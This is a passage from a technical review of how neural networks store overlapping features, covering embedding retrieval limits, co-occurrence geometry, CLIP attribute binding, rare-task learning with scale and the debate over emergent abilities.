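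In the shared solution, each input used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the largest output became the one for the second input in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network used these patterns to compute its outputs. Gradient descent can therefore find shared computation, but whether it does depends on both the loss and the number of neurons.

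### When one vector has to select two documents

Document search is a practical case where width may limit combinations. Many search systems convert each query and each document into a single vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's vector. If any pair of documents might be the right answer to some query, then for every pair there must be a possible query vector that scores both documents above all the others.

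Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that an embedding's number of dimensions limits which sets of documents queries can return. Their LIMIT dataset contains 50,000 short documents about what people like, and each query asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has two correct documents, drawn from a group of 46 that has 1,035 possible pairs. Leading embedding models placed fewer than 20% of the correct documents among their first 100 results, while BM25, an older method that matches words, did far better.

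The number of dimensions alone does not explain this failure. With exact arithmetic, four dimensions are enough to select any pair from any number of documents. Each document gets its own number t and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For any two documents numbered a and b, there is a query whose scores equal −(t − a)²(t − b)², up to a constant shared by all documents. This expression is zero for a and b and negative for all the others, so a and b score highest.

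The difficulty is precision. If 46 documents are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, a wrong document can score as little as a quarter of a millionth below a correct one, while other scores differ by almost 1. Rounding or a slight error in the query vector could change the ranking. More dimensions can separate the pairs by wider margins.

Weller and colleagues also adjusted the query and document vectors directly by gradient descent, without a language model, to see how many documents a given width could handle. Extrapolating from small widths, they estimated that 512 dimensions could handle every pair among about 500,000 documents. The 46 documents in LIMIT are far fewer, so the models' poor results must come largely from how they turn text into vectors.

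## How co-occurrence arranges features

The calculations so far mostly assumed that features appear independently, so it mattered little which ones overlapped. In real data, fur usually comes with ears and eyes, and windows with doors, but fur and windows appear together less often. These patterns affect how a network arranges its features' arrows, and therefore which combinations it can read accurately.

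### Right angles, opposites and mergers

Elhage and colleagues studied the effect of co-occurrence by changing the data for their small compressing network. In a correlated pair, the two features appeared only together, although their strengths varied independently. In an anti-correlated pair, only one feature could be present at a time.

When the network had to fit two correlated pairs of features into two dimensions, it placed the features in each pair at right angles, where they could not interfere. When the pairs were anti-correlated, it placed the two features in each pair in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs, it arranged the six features in a hexagon, with the features in each pair 60 degrees apart, where they strengthened each other's readings.

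Correlated features can also merge. Elhage and colleagues took the three correlated pairs and made them gradually more common. When each pair was present in at most about 5% of inputs, all six arrows stayed separate. Beyond that, the pairs merged one at a time, and above about 25% every pair had merged. A merged pair has a single arrow, which records the sum of the two features and loses the difference between them.

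A simplified case shows how co-occurrence can decide between opposing and merging. Suppose red and square are each simply present or absent, are equally common, and have one dimension between them. In the opposed code, their arrows have length 1 and point in opposite directions. In the merged code, both arrows point the same way and have a squared length of ½. After the ReLU, the readings for red and square are:

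| Input | Opposed code | Merged code |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Square only | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Red and square | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The opposed code fails only on red squares, with a squared error of 2. The merged code gets red squares right but has a squared error of ½ when only one feature is present. Suppose each feature appears in 10% of inputs. If 1% of inputs contain both, the average error is 0.02 for the opposed code and 0.09 for the merged one. If 8% contain both, the averages are 0.16 and 0.02. The two codes have the same average error when a third of the red inputs are also square.

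### Interference that helps

In the merged code, half of each correct reading for a red square comes from interference. The reading for red, for example, gets ½ from red's own arrow and ½ from square's. This interference is constructive because the overlapping features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) looked for constructive interference in a network trained on real text.

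They treated words as features. From WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each input was a list of zeros and ones recording which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, regardless of their order or how often they appeared. They trained a network of the same form as the one used by Elhage and colleagues to compress each list and then restore it, using about 1.6 million inputs. In this design, the features co-occur in realistic patterns and the experimenters know them in advance, which they would not inside a language model.

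The restored value of word i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal from word i itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other words. If words occur independently, this interference is only noise, but if they tend to occur together, it carries information about whether word i is present.

This is easiest to see when the data have low rank, meaning that inputs vary along fewer independent directions than there are features. If red and square always appear together, for example, there are two features but only one direction of variation. If the number of directions is no greater than the width, a network without a ReLU can restore every input exactly. The restored value then equals xᵢ, so the interference must supply whatever the signal lacks:

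interference = (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ

Interference from co-occurring features rises and falls with the feature it affects. Text is only approximately low rank, so the best linear network loses some information when it keeps only the principal components, the directions along which inputs vary most. This loss causes errors, including false readings for absent words, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of them. A single network can therefore use helpful interference and filter out some of the harmful kind.

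The shared solution also needs smaller weights. In a linear network that reconstructs its inputs from m principal components, the squared lengths of all the arrows add up to m. If a network instead gives every feature an arrow of length about 1 and filters out the interference, they add up to roughly the number of features. With 10,000 words and a width of 200, the two sums are 200 and roughly 10,000. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, therefore pushes training towards constructive interference.

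A narrow representation also leads a network to arrange features by co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues made artificial data with 12 features in a ring, where neighbours often appeared together. At widths below 6, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. From width 6, which has just enough room for six opposed pairs, it switched to opposed pairs and relied on the ReLU. At width 12, every feature had its own dimension and the features no longer formed a circle.

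Differences in the data explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Elhage and colleagues, who found correlated features at right angles. The strengths of their paired features varied independently, so a network that merged a pair lost a lot of information. In text, much of the variation lies along a few shared directions, so a network can reconstruct many words fairly well without separating each one from the words it occurs with.

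### The circle of months

In WikiText, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". Prieto and colleagues plotted a width-1,000 network's vectors for the 12 months along the two directions in which they varied most. The months formed a circle in calendar order. Plotting the raw word data the same way also gave a circle. A linear readout recovered the months from the network's representation, explaining 98% of the variance, even though no two months' vectors were at right angles.

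Seasonal words lined up with the months in which they usually appear, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". When all 12 months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its restored value was 0.2 instead of the correct 1. In 81% of the test inputs that contained "Christmas", the other words brought its reading closer to 1.

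The effect was stronger for "Beatles". On its own, the word was almost impossible to recover, but on ordinary test inputs the network explained more than half of its variance. Words that often accompany "Beatles" supplied most of the evidence for it. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

Prieto and colleagues also found circles and clusters in a small two-layer language model trained to report which words had appeared so far. That task still rewards storing words, whereas commercial language models learn mainly by predicting the next word. Researchers have found circles of months in commercial models too, and co-occurrence offers a simple explanation for them.

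Circles can also have causes other than co-occurrence. Networks trained on clock-like arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, arrange those numbers in circles even when no pair appears together more often than another. Prieto and colleagues made a similar point with a network trained to say whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another. Its representations contained the cities' coordinates because the task required them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the dimensions that held the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those dimensions.

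### What changes as width grows

At width 200, the words in the text experiment formed clusters by subject, and the science cluster contained smaller ones for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. At width 800, the clusters were weaker, but Prieto and colleagues restored them by adding weight decay. A wider network can therefore keep using constructive interference if its training favours small weights.

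Different groups of words separated at different widths. The months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues link these differences to how often words appear and how strongly they are correlated. At width 800, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words to a modest standard, while another 4,073 words needed a readout with a ReLU.

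A word's position can be meaningful even if the network can't recover the word. Words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still formed clusters by subject. A rare medical term may lie near other medical terms because it occurs with them, even though little in the representation distinguishes it from them. Grouped features are therefore weak evidence that a network can use each feature separately, as it would have to in a new combination.

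### How firmly the data fix the arrangement

If co-occurrence determines which features overlap, two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights should end up with similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a network trained to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in its input. One layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, which forced the arrows representing the classes to overlap.

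One experiment used three kinds of data. In the first, evidence for each class appeared independently. In the second, it appeared together with evidence for one partner class. In the third, the classes formed a cycle, and neighbouring classes often appeared together. Ten networks were trained on each kind of data, and each of the 45 pairs was compared by correlating the overlaps between classes in one network with the overlaps between the same classes in the other. A correlation of 1 means the two networks had the same pattern of overlaps.

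| Classes and width | Independent | Paired | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, width 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, width 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, width 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Pairing constrained each class relative to only one other, which left much of the arrangement to chance, especially with many classes. The cycle constrained each class relative to all the others.

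Networks with similar arrangements were also vulnerable to similar adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. In networks with seven classes and two dimensions, attacks designed for one network also worked on another 5% of the time with independent data, 33% with paired data and 98% with cyclic data.

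Stevinson and colleagues also found consistent arrangements in image classifiers, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between training runs. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had arrows closer together, even though each image had only one label and so the two never appeared together. The researchers suggest that the arrangement reflected which classes the network tended to confuse. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other images, its accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that changed from run to run. Co-occurrence is therefore only one influence on which features overlap.

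### When features from different domains first meet

These findings suggest that superposition may do the most harm to new combinations of features from different domains. Training penalises interference only on inputs that occur in the training data. If two features never occur together, their arrows can overlap without raising the loss, and a crowded network gains room by making them overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives marine biology and abstract algebra as an example of two features that could share dimensions. On the first input that involves both, such as a question about applying group theory to the symmetries of starfish, each feature would disturb the reading of the other.

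The opposed pair is the extreme case. If the training data contains no red squares, the network can represent red and square as opposite directions in one dimension without making any errors. A second dimension could not lower the loss, so no update would separate the two directions. When the network is then given its first red square, with both features at equal strength, they cancel and both read as zero. If red is at full strength and square is at only 0.6, the network reads a weak red of 0.4 and no square.

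The loss penalises interference between features only on inputs that occur in training. Weight decay applies whatever the inputs are, but it doesn't change the angle between feature vectors that point in opposite directions, because two vectors of length 1 have the same total squared length at any angle. The starting weights matter more, because in a wide network two feature vectors start out nearly at right angles and may stay there if training doesn't move them.

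Features that never occur together can overlap harmlessly only in some cases. If the arrows for red and square point in similar directions, every red circle produces a false reading for square. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this alternating interference, and distinguishes it from simultaneous interference, which occurs when both features are present. A ReLU and a negative bias can remove alternating interference if the overlap is negative or small. Harmless overlap is therefore mostly negative, which makes the features weaken each other when both are present.

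Even when overlap between features doesn't increase training error, something has to cause it, such as a shortage of dimensions. If Elhage and colleagues had given their two anti-correlated pairs of features four dimensions instead of two, placing all four features at right angles would have fit the training data equally well and would also have worked for new combinations.

The easiest part to challenge is the prediction that red and square corrupt each other's readings when they first appear together. If their directions overlapped only as much as random directions typically do, appearing together would change each reading by about 4% at width 768 and 1% at width 8,192. A single new pair should then be almost harmless, and an opposed pair would fail only in very small networks.

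This reply works when only two features are active, but a real question activates many features from each domain. Suppose every marine biology feature has a component of 0.14 along one shared axis, every abstract algebra feature has a component of −0.14 along it, and the features have no other overlap. Two features from the same field then overlap by about 0.02, and two from different fields by about −0.02. If 20 algebra features are present at full strength, they lower each biology reading by 0.4. If the signs were random, 20 overlaps of the same size would mostly cancel and typically change the reading by only 0.09. Training could favour such an axis because the overlaps within each field support features that often appear together.

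A network may also use far fewer dimensions than its width allows. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers of width 384 with increasing weight decay, and the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in their representations fell from 29 to 6. As it fell, the correlation between the overlaps among classes and the effects of attacks on the other classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These classifiers had only ten classes to separate, so a language model would probably need many more dimensions.

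Some evidence suggests that overlaps between unrelated features in language models are not random. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied two small language models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features. They found pairs of features that interfered with each other despite having unrelated meanings. Interventions based on patterns shared by the two models also predictably changed the behaviour of larger models, including one with 70 billion weights. The larger models' greater width had not removed these patterns, but the result does not show that the patterns cause errors on new combinations of features.

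Attacks on small networks give more direct evidence of harm, since they activate features in combinations that ordinary data do not contain. When Stevinson and colleagues gave their artificial task as many dimensions as classes, the feature directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With four classes per dimension, accuracy under attack was 11% with two dimensions and 34% with five, so adding dimensions helped even when the ratio of classes to dimensions stayed the same. These attacks search for the most damaging combination, so they may overstate the harm from an unusual question.

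Unfamiliar combinations can also fail because a feature that relies on constructive interference loses support when the features that usually appear with it are absent, even if nothing opposes it. In the text experiment by Prieto and colleagues, the abbreviation "mbar", a unit of air pressure, benefited from interference in every test input that contained it, with terms such as "barometric" raising its reading. In an unusual context, the network could not recover it. A word like this could fail in its first cross-domain sentence because the sentence contains none of the usual weather vocabulary.

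*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) is the most direct test of the whole argument. It measures the angles between a model's representations of separate concepts and checks whether they predict errors when the concepts appear together. In SCAN, an artificial task of translating simple commands into sequences of actions, smaller angles (more overlap) went with more errors across several model sizes and kinds of training data. In language models asked for facts in several languages, the angle between the representation of a fact and the dimensions used for a language predicted how accurately the model recalled the fact. These results fit the view that overlap harms combination, but they do not establish cause, because an unfamiliar or poorly learned concept might have both a representation that overlaps with others and a high error rate.

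A network can also fail on a new combination without interference. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that stores a well-organised vector for each entry. The table has nothing to return for an entry it lacks, however orderly its vectors are. Similarly, a network may represent red and square at right angles but have no later neuron that responds properly to both. Overlap plausibly causes some failures, especially in narrow or strongly compressed representations, but a failure on a new combination is not by itself evidence of overlap.

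### Overlapping neurons in CLIP

CLIP is an obvious place to look for harmful overlap between features because it matched captions with swapped colours to images only slightly better than chance. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) proposed that CLIP makes these errors because the same neurons respond to several features. They first used a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect how well CLIP matches it to a text. Given an image of a red square and a green circle and the text "a green square", the method highlighted both shapes.

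The researchers then made 500 simple images containing up to five objects, with 16 possible features (five shapes, six colours and five positions). For each of 24,576 neurons in CLIP's image encoder, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each feature appeared. They defined a feature's affinity for the neuron as its share of this count. They kept the 1,000 most selective neurons, one of which responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

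Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues scored the overlap between two features by adding their affinities across the 1,000 neurons. They compared this score with how far apart CLIP placed images of the two features, and with how often an image lay closer to the average for the wrong feature. Pairs with higher scores tended to be closer together and to produce more of these errors. The researchers describe the correlation as weak, but they conclude that superposition is a key bottleneck for attaching attributes to objects.

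This correlation cannot show that shared neurons cause the errors. Two shapes that look alike might activate the same neurons and also produce similar image vectors, without the first causing the second. To test for causation, researchers could change how much two features share neurons, keep the rest of the network as similar as possible, and check whether CLIP gets better at matching colours to objects.

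A more basic problem with the score is that two features can score highly without sharing a neuron. Suppose one neuron responds only to red and another only to square. The affinities for red and square add up to 1 on each neuron, so the pair scores 2. If both neurons respond equally to red and square, each affinity is ½, and the pair still scores 2. Multiplying the affinities before adding them across neurons would give 0 in the first case and ½ in the second.

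The error measure does not test binding either, because it records only whether CLIP's image vectors keep two features apart. A model could separate red from square perfectly and still not encode which object is red. Koishigarina and colleagues tested binding more directly by training probes on CLIP. The probes succeeded, which suggests that, at least in those scenes, overlap had not destroyed the information about which colour belonged to which object.

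## Why larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss

A network has to learn two features before it can combine them, and many features matter only for tasks that are rare in the training data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why large models learn some rare tasks that smaller ones never do, even when the smaller models could perform those tasks if trained on them directly. The first is that common tasks use up a narrow network's dimensions. The second is that updates for common tasks can undo what the network learns from each rare example before the next one arrives.

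### When more data is enough

A small model may miss a task only because it has trained on too little data. To separate this from a real limit on size, Huang and colleagues start from a formula that fits the loss of many language models:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

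Huang and colleagues compare a large model with a smaller one that has a higher loss. The large model's training is compute-optimal, which means its size and amount of data give the lowest loss for the computing power used. The smaller model then gets unlimited data. If it can match the large model's loss, they call the difference in loss learnable via data scaling. If its loss stays higher by more than a small margin, they call the difference learnable via model scaling.

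With the exponents Huang and colleagues quote (0.46 for weights and 0.51 for data), the formula implies that a compute-optimal model's loss above L₀ is about 1.9 times what the same model would reach with unlimited data. Given enough data, a model with a quarter as many weights could just about match the compute-optimal model's loss, but a model with a tenth as many could not. These ratios depend on the exponents. Huang and colleagues use the formula only as motivation, since the power laws may not hold with unlimited data. The formula also describes total loss, so it doesn't show which tasks the smaller model would miss.

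### Which features a narrow network keeps

Researchers trained small networks on a mixture of up to 32 artificial tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task depends on its own block of them. The correct answer is the numbers in that block, each multiplied by its own fixed amount, so some affect the answer much more than others. The network first compresses the whole input into m numbers, where m is its width. All the tasks share this step. The network then computes each task's answer from the m numbers, using a separate table of weights for each task.

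The numbers in a task's block are its features. A feature's strength, λ, is the average squared error that results from leaving it out. If the task makes up a fraction π of the training data, leaving out the feature raises the average loss by

u = πλ

Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. The network has no ReLU, so it gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions, as in the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues. The best network of width m therefore keeps the m features with the highest utility. A direction that mixes several features does no better, because it captures only a weighted average of their utilities.

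A network may therefore miss a task because the task is rare or because it is complex, meaning the answer depends on many features of modest strength.

In the simplest test of this rule, each of 32 tasks had one feature, all equally strong. Networks with 1 to 64 dimensions learned almost exactly one task per dimension, up to all 32, starting with the most frequent. In a version with several features per task, Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 to a million updates, and the networks still made no progress on the tasks they had not learned before. When the rarer tasks were made more complex, utility still predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone did not, because the networks learned some strong features of rare tasks before weak features of common ones.

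### When two rare tasks need the same feature

Suppose 92% of the training examples belong to a common task about photographs, whose five features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Another 4% ask whether a pencil drawing shows a square, and the last 4% ask whether a written description mentions one. Each rare task needs a single feature of strength 1. As the width grows, the network adds features in this order, with utilities in brackets:

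| Width | Separate features for squares | One shared feature for squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photograph 1 (0.92) | Photograph 1 (0.92) |
| 2 | Photograph 2 (0.23) | Photograph 2 (0.23) |
| 3 | Photograph 3 (0.102) | Photograph 3 (0.102) |
| 4 | Photograph 4 (0.0575) | Squares (0.08) |
| 5 | Squares in drawings (0.04) | Photograph 4 (0.0575) |
| 6 | Squares in descriptions (0.04) | Photograph 5 (0.037) |
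| 7 | Photograph 5 (0.037) | |

With separate features, a network of width 4 removes about 92% of the total error but learns nothing about either rare task. At width 5, learning either rare task would reduce the error equally, so the starting weights determine how the fifth dimension is divided between them. The network needs width 6 to learn both fully.

If drawings and descriptions share one feature for squares, its utility is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. This ranks it ahead of the fourth photograph feature, so a network of width 4 can serve both rare tasks. This follows from Huang and colleagues' formula, but they did not test it because no two of their tasks shared a feature.

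Partial sharing can help a smaller network learn part of two tasks, but it can also increase the width needed to learn both fully. Suppose the two features for squares are 60 degrees apart. The formula then gives a utility of 0.06 to the direction halfway between them and 0.02 to the direction that separates them. A network of width 4 keeps the halfway direction and captures 75% of each rare task's feature. Capturing both features completely requires width 7, one more than if they had nothing in common.

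The formula also assumes that both tasks depend on the same part of the input. Pixels and words share no such part, so a real network would first have to convert both into the same feature. That conversion depends on the pathways that the two domains share.

Drawing red squares can be treated as a rare task. If red squares make up one training image in ten thousand, a feature specific to them has low utility, and only a wide network will keep it. If red squares never appear in training, the feature has zero utility at every width. A wider network might still draw a red square, but only by using what it learned from other images.

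### Learning and forgetting

The utility rule describes the best arrangement for a given width, but it doesn't explain how a network can learn a task that appears once in hundreds of updates.

Each task changes the network only as far as the network still gets that task wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient for the common tasks is never larger than

2√(u₁δ)

where u₁ is the utility of the most useful common feature and δ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not learned. In the example with separate features, suppose a network uses all its dimensions for photographs. Then δ is 0.094 at width 3, 0.037 at width 4 and zero at width 5, where the photograph task stops producing updates.

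Now suppose a few drawings turn one of the network's directions slightly, away from its weakest photograph feature and towards the feature for squares in drawings. Turning it through an angle θ changes the average loss by

(u_photograph − u_square) sin²θ

At width 4, the weakest photograph feature has a utility of 0.0575, compared with 0.04 for the square, so the turn raises the average loss and later updates for photographs reverse it. At width 5, the weakest photograph feature has a utility of 0.037, below the square's 0.04, so the turn lowers the average loss and training tends to continue it.

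A narrow network gets caught in what Huang and colleagues call an update-and-forget loop. It makes some progress on a batch of rare examples, updates for common tasks undo that progress, and it has to start almost from the beginning on the next rare batch. This is gradient interference, in which updates for one task disturb what the network learned for another. Interference between active features is a different problem that affects how accurately the network reads a single input. Liu and colleagues found that it also decreases as networks get wider.

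Huang and colleagues calculate how quickly a one-dimensional network loses its progress on the rare task. After G updates for the common task with step size η, about e^(−2ηG) of that progress remains. With a step size of 0.01, about 82% remains after ten updates and 13% after a hundred.

To test the effect of spacing, the researchers withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 updates and then put all the missed examples into one batch. The total number of rare examples was the same for every gap. In narrow networks, the rare feature appeared after each of these batches and had almost vanished by the next one. Wide networks kept enough of it to build on. Longer gaps did some harm at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

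The training procedure capped the size of each update, so one batch full of rare examples may have changed the network less than the same examples spread over many batches. That could account for some of the harm, but it would not explain why the narrow networks lost their gains between rare batches.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes how individual features can change when a network learns one task and then another. An update can rotate a feature's vector towards those of other features or shorten it, and either change can reduce the feature's capacity. An update can also rotate the vector away from the direction that later layers read while leaving the feature's capacity intact. In that case, adjusting the readout is enough to recover the lost ability.

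In the simplified model, a feature that the new task never activates receives no update, although weight decay can still shrink it. The worst damage occurs when both tasks use a feature but it counts towards opposite answers. For example, if a square counts towards "yes" in drawings and towards "no" in descriptions, training on descriptions can disturb the feature that the drawing task relies on. The utility formula leaves out this risk of sharing features.

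### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion weights, using the design of OLMo, an openly available model family. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of text over about 50,000 updates. They added to this text examples of two invented tasks that were very unlikely to appear in ordinary writing.

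Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a number from 0 to 99 that the model was never given. In the comparison task, a third token showed whether the first token's number was lower than the second's. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that the number for "address" is lower than the number for "analyze". In the modular-addition task, the third token was the one whose number equaled the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing, so the model was tested on new pairings of tokens from the training examples.

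The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. In the comparison task, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ meant one example in each batch of about 4 million tokens, so each of the 5,000 training pairs would appear about ten times during training. The lowest frequency meant one example in every ten batches, so each pair would appear about once.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. They also did better on the test pairs, so they had not simply memorized the training examples. Huang and colleagues show the accuracies as colours on a grid, without giving the numbers. Modular addition was harder, and only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

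The results are also relevant to whether smaller models miss rare tasks because they learn slowly or because their size limits them. Huang and colleagues compared models at points in training where they had the same loss on ordinary text. When comparison examples had frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes had roughly the same loss on the task. Larger models reached these points with less data, but otherwise learned in much the same way. At a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their task loss levelled off at different values.

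The spacing of examples also mattered here. Huang and colleagues kept the overall frequency of comparison examples the same but varied the gaps between them, from one example in every batch, to 10 in every tenth batch, and up to 100 in every hundredth. Small gaps gave almost identical results, but large ones left the models with a higher task loss.

Researchers looked for the directions that the models used in the comparison task and found one in the first layer that ordered the tokens by their hidden numbers. At the same task frequency, larger models represented this order more clearly. For modular addition, the larger models contained more of the circular patterns that networks often use for clock-like arithmetic.

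Huang and colleagues also compared gradients in the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction. In batches with task examples, the similarity between the whole batch's gradient and the task's gradient was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the model with a billion weights and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the model with 300 million. The similarity between the task's gradient and the gradient from ordinary text alone was close to zero in the billion-weight model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million weights.

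They attribute the similarity of 0.10 to chance collisions between ordinary text and the task. This similarity is weak evidence that ordinary text undid learning of the task, because a positive value means that the same small update lowers both losses. Gradients with more entries also tend to be closer to perpendicular, so some of the difference between the models would occur regardless of what they had learned. The spacing results are stronger evidence, as is the finding that examples inserted every hundred batches lowered the task loss more in larger models.

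Huang and colleagues do not present this as a complete account of why size helps. Some tasks may be impossible for a small network to represent, and larger networks also learn more from each example. The researchers did not test models with more than 4 billion weights, models trained for much longer than usual, or extremely rare tasks. In the language models, they varied task frequency but not complexity, because they had no good way to measure how complex a natural task is.

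### Facts that arrive together

If features have many different utilities, a network should learn them gradually as it widens. When a large group of facts have the same utility, the change can be much sharper. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) produced a sharp change in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's date and city of birth, university, subject of study and employer.

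With 320,000 biographies in the mixture, models below a certain size recalled almost none of the facts. Just above that size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The proportion of biographies in the training data had a similar threshold. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25% of its training data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights and four times as many biographies had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the data and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

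More training did not remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost none of them.

They explain this by comparing how much a model gains from each extra bit of capacity. The gains from web text diminish because the model learns the most useful patterns first, while the gain from biographies is the same for every fact because all the facts are equally common. A small model gains more by using every bit for web text. Once the gain from web text falls below the gain from biographies, all the extra capacity should go to biographies until the model has learned them all. This is the same principle as the utility rule, applied to bits of information instead of dimensions.

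The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size and α describes how quickly its loss on web text falls as it grows. Gu and colleagues measured α at 0.283, so the predicted exponent is 1.283. In a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the exponent was 1.152. At that exponent, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

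A model can also learn more facts when its training data contain fewer of them. With 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-weight model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up a small enough share of the training data to preserve its general abilities. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56.25% of the biographies and repeated those more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

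They found similar thresholds when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not limited to recalling facts. They expect the effect to be less visible in varied data such as Wikipedia, where different facts have different thresholds.

An earlier theory applies this idea to everything a language model learns. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that knowledge and skills come in separate units called quanta, and that a model learns the most frequently used quanta first. It may learn each one suddenly, but there are so many that its average loss still falls smoothly. If the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law, the loss follows the same formula as in weak superposition, with unlearned quanta in place of dropped features.

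Michaud and colleagues used gradients to sort a language model's behaviour into such skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched how loss falls as models grow. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory is less accurate for training time, usually underestimating how quickly loss falls as training continues. This may mean that skills affect one another during training, as they do in Huang and colleagues' account. Huang and colleagues rank features by both strength and frequency, so a rare but simple skill can come before the finer details of a common one.

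### Are the jumps real?

Some researchers doubt that many of these abilities appear suddenly. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that apparent jumps often come from the way tests are scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example. A model's underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of its size, but the test counts only scores above a pass mark, so the result changes from fail to pass at one particular size.

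Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, and most of the curves became smooth, according to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They accepted that some real jumps might remain.

Other researchers have found thresholds that still appear under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, at different points in training. It measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, a related measure of error. Like accuracy, both began to improve only when the loss on the main training data fell below a certain value. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold in continuous loss for the biographies they added.

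Researchers also disagree about what should count as a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that four models of increasing size could score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% without meeting the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used.

A real jump in ability across one series of models may still be weak evidence of the size at which that ability becomes possible, because results vary between random seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below the size at which most did, so a researcher who trained only one network at each size could easily overestimate the minimum.

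A similar pattern appeared in a language model with 500 million weights. Its last attention layer and output layer were replaced with random weights, and 80 such versions were trained on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions failed even to answer in the required format. At 10%, some recovered the format and others failed completely, and above 20% all of them recovered it. A model three times as large consistently recovered it at 10%. Extra size and extra examples could therefore partly replace each other, as utility would suggest.

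Some of this variation may arise because tasks compete for room in the model. At width 5 in the example with separate features, the two rare tasks were equally useful, and the starting weights determined how they shared the fifth dimension. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that abilities compete in small models, and that the starting weights and the order of the data affect which ones the model learns.

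### Telling the explanations apart

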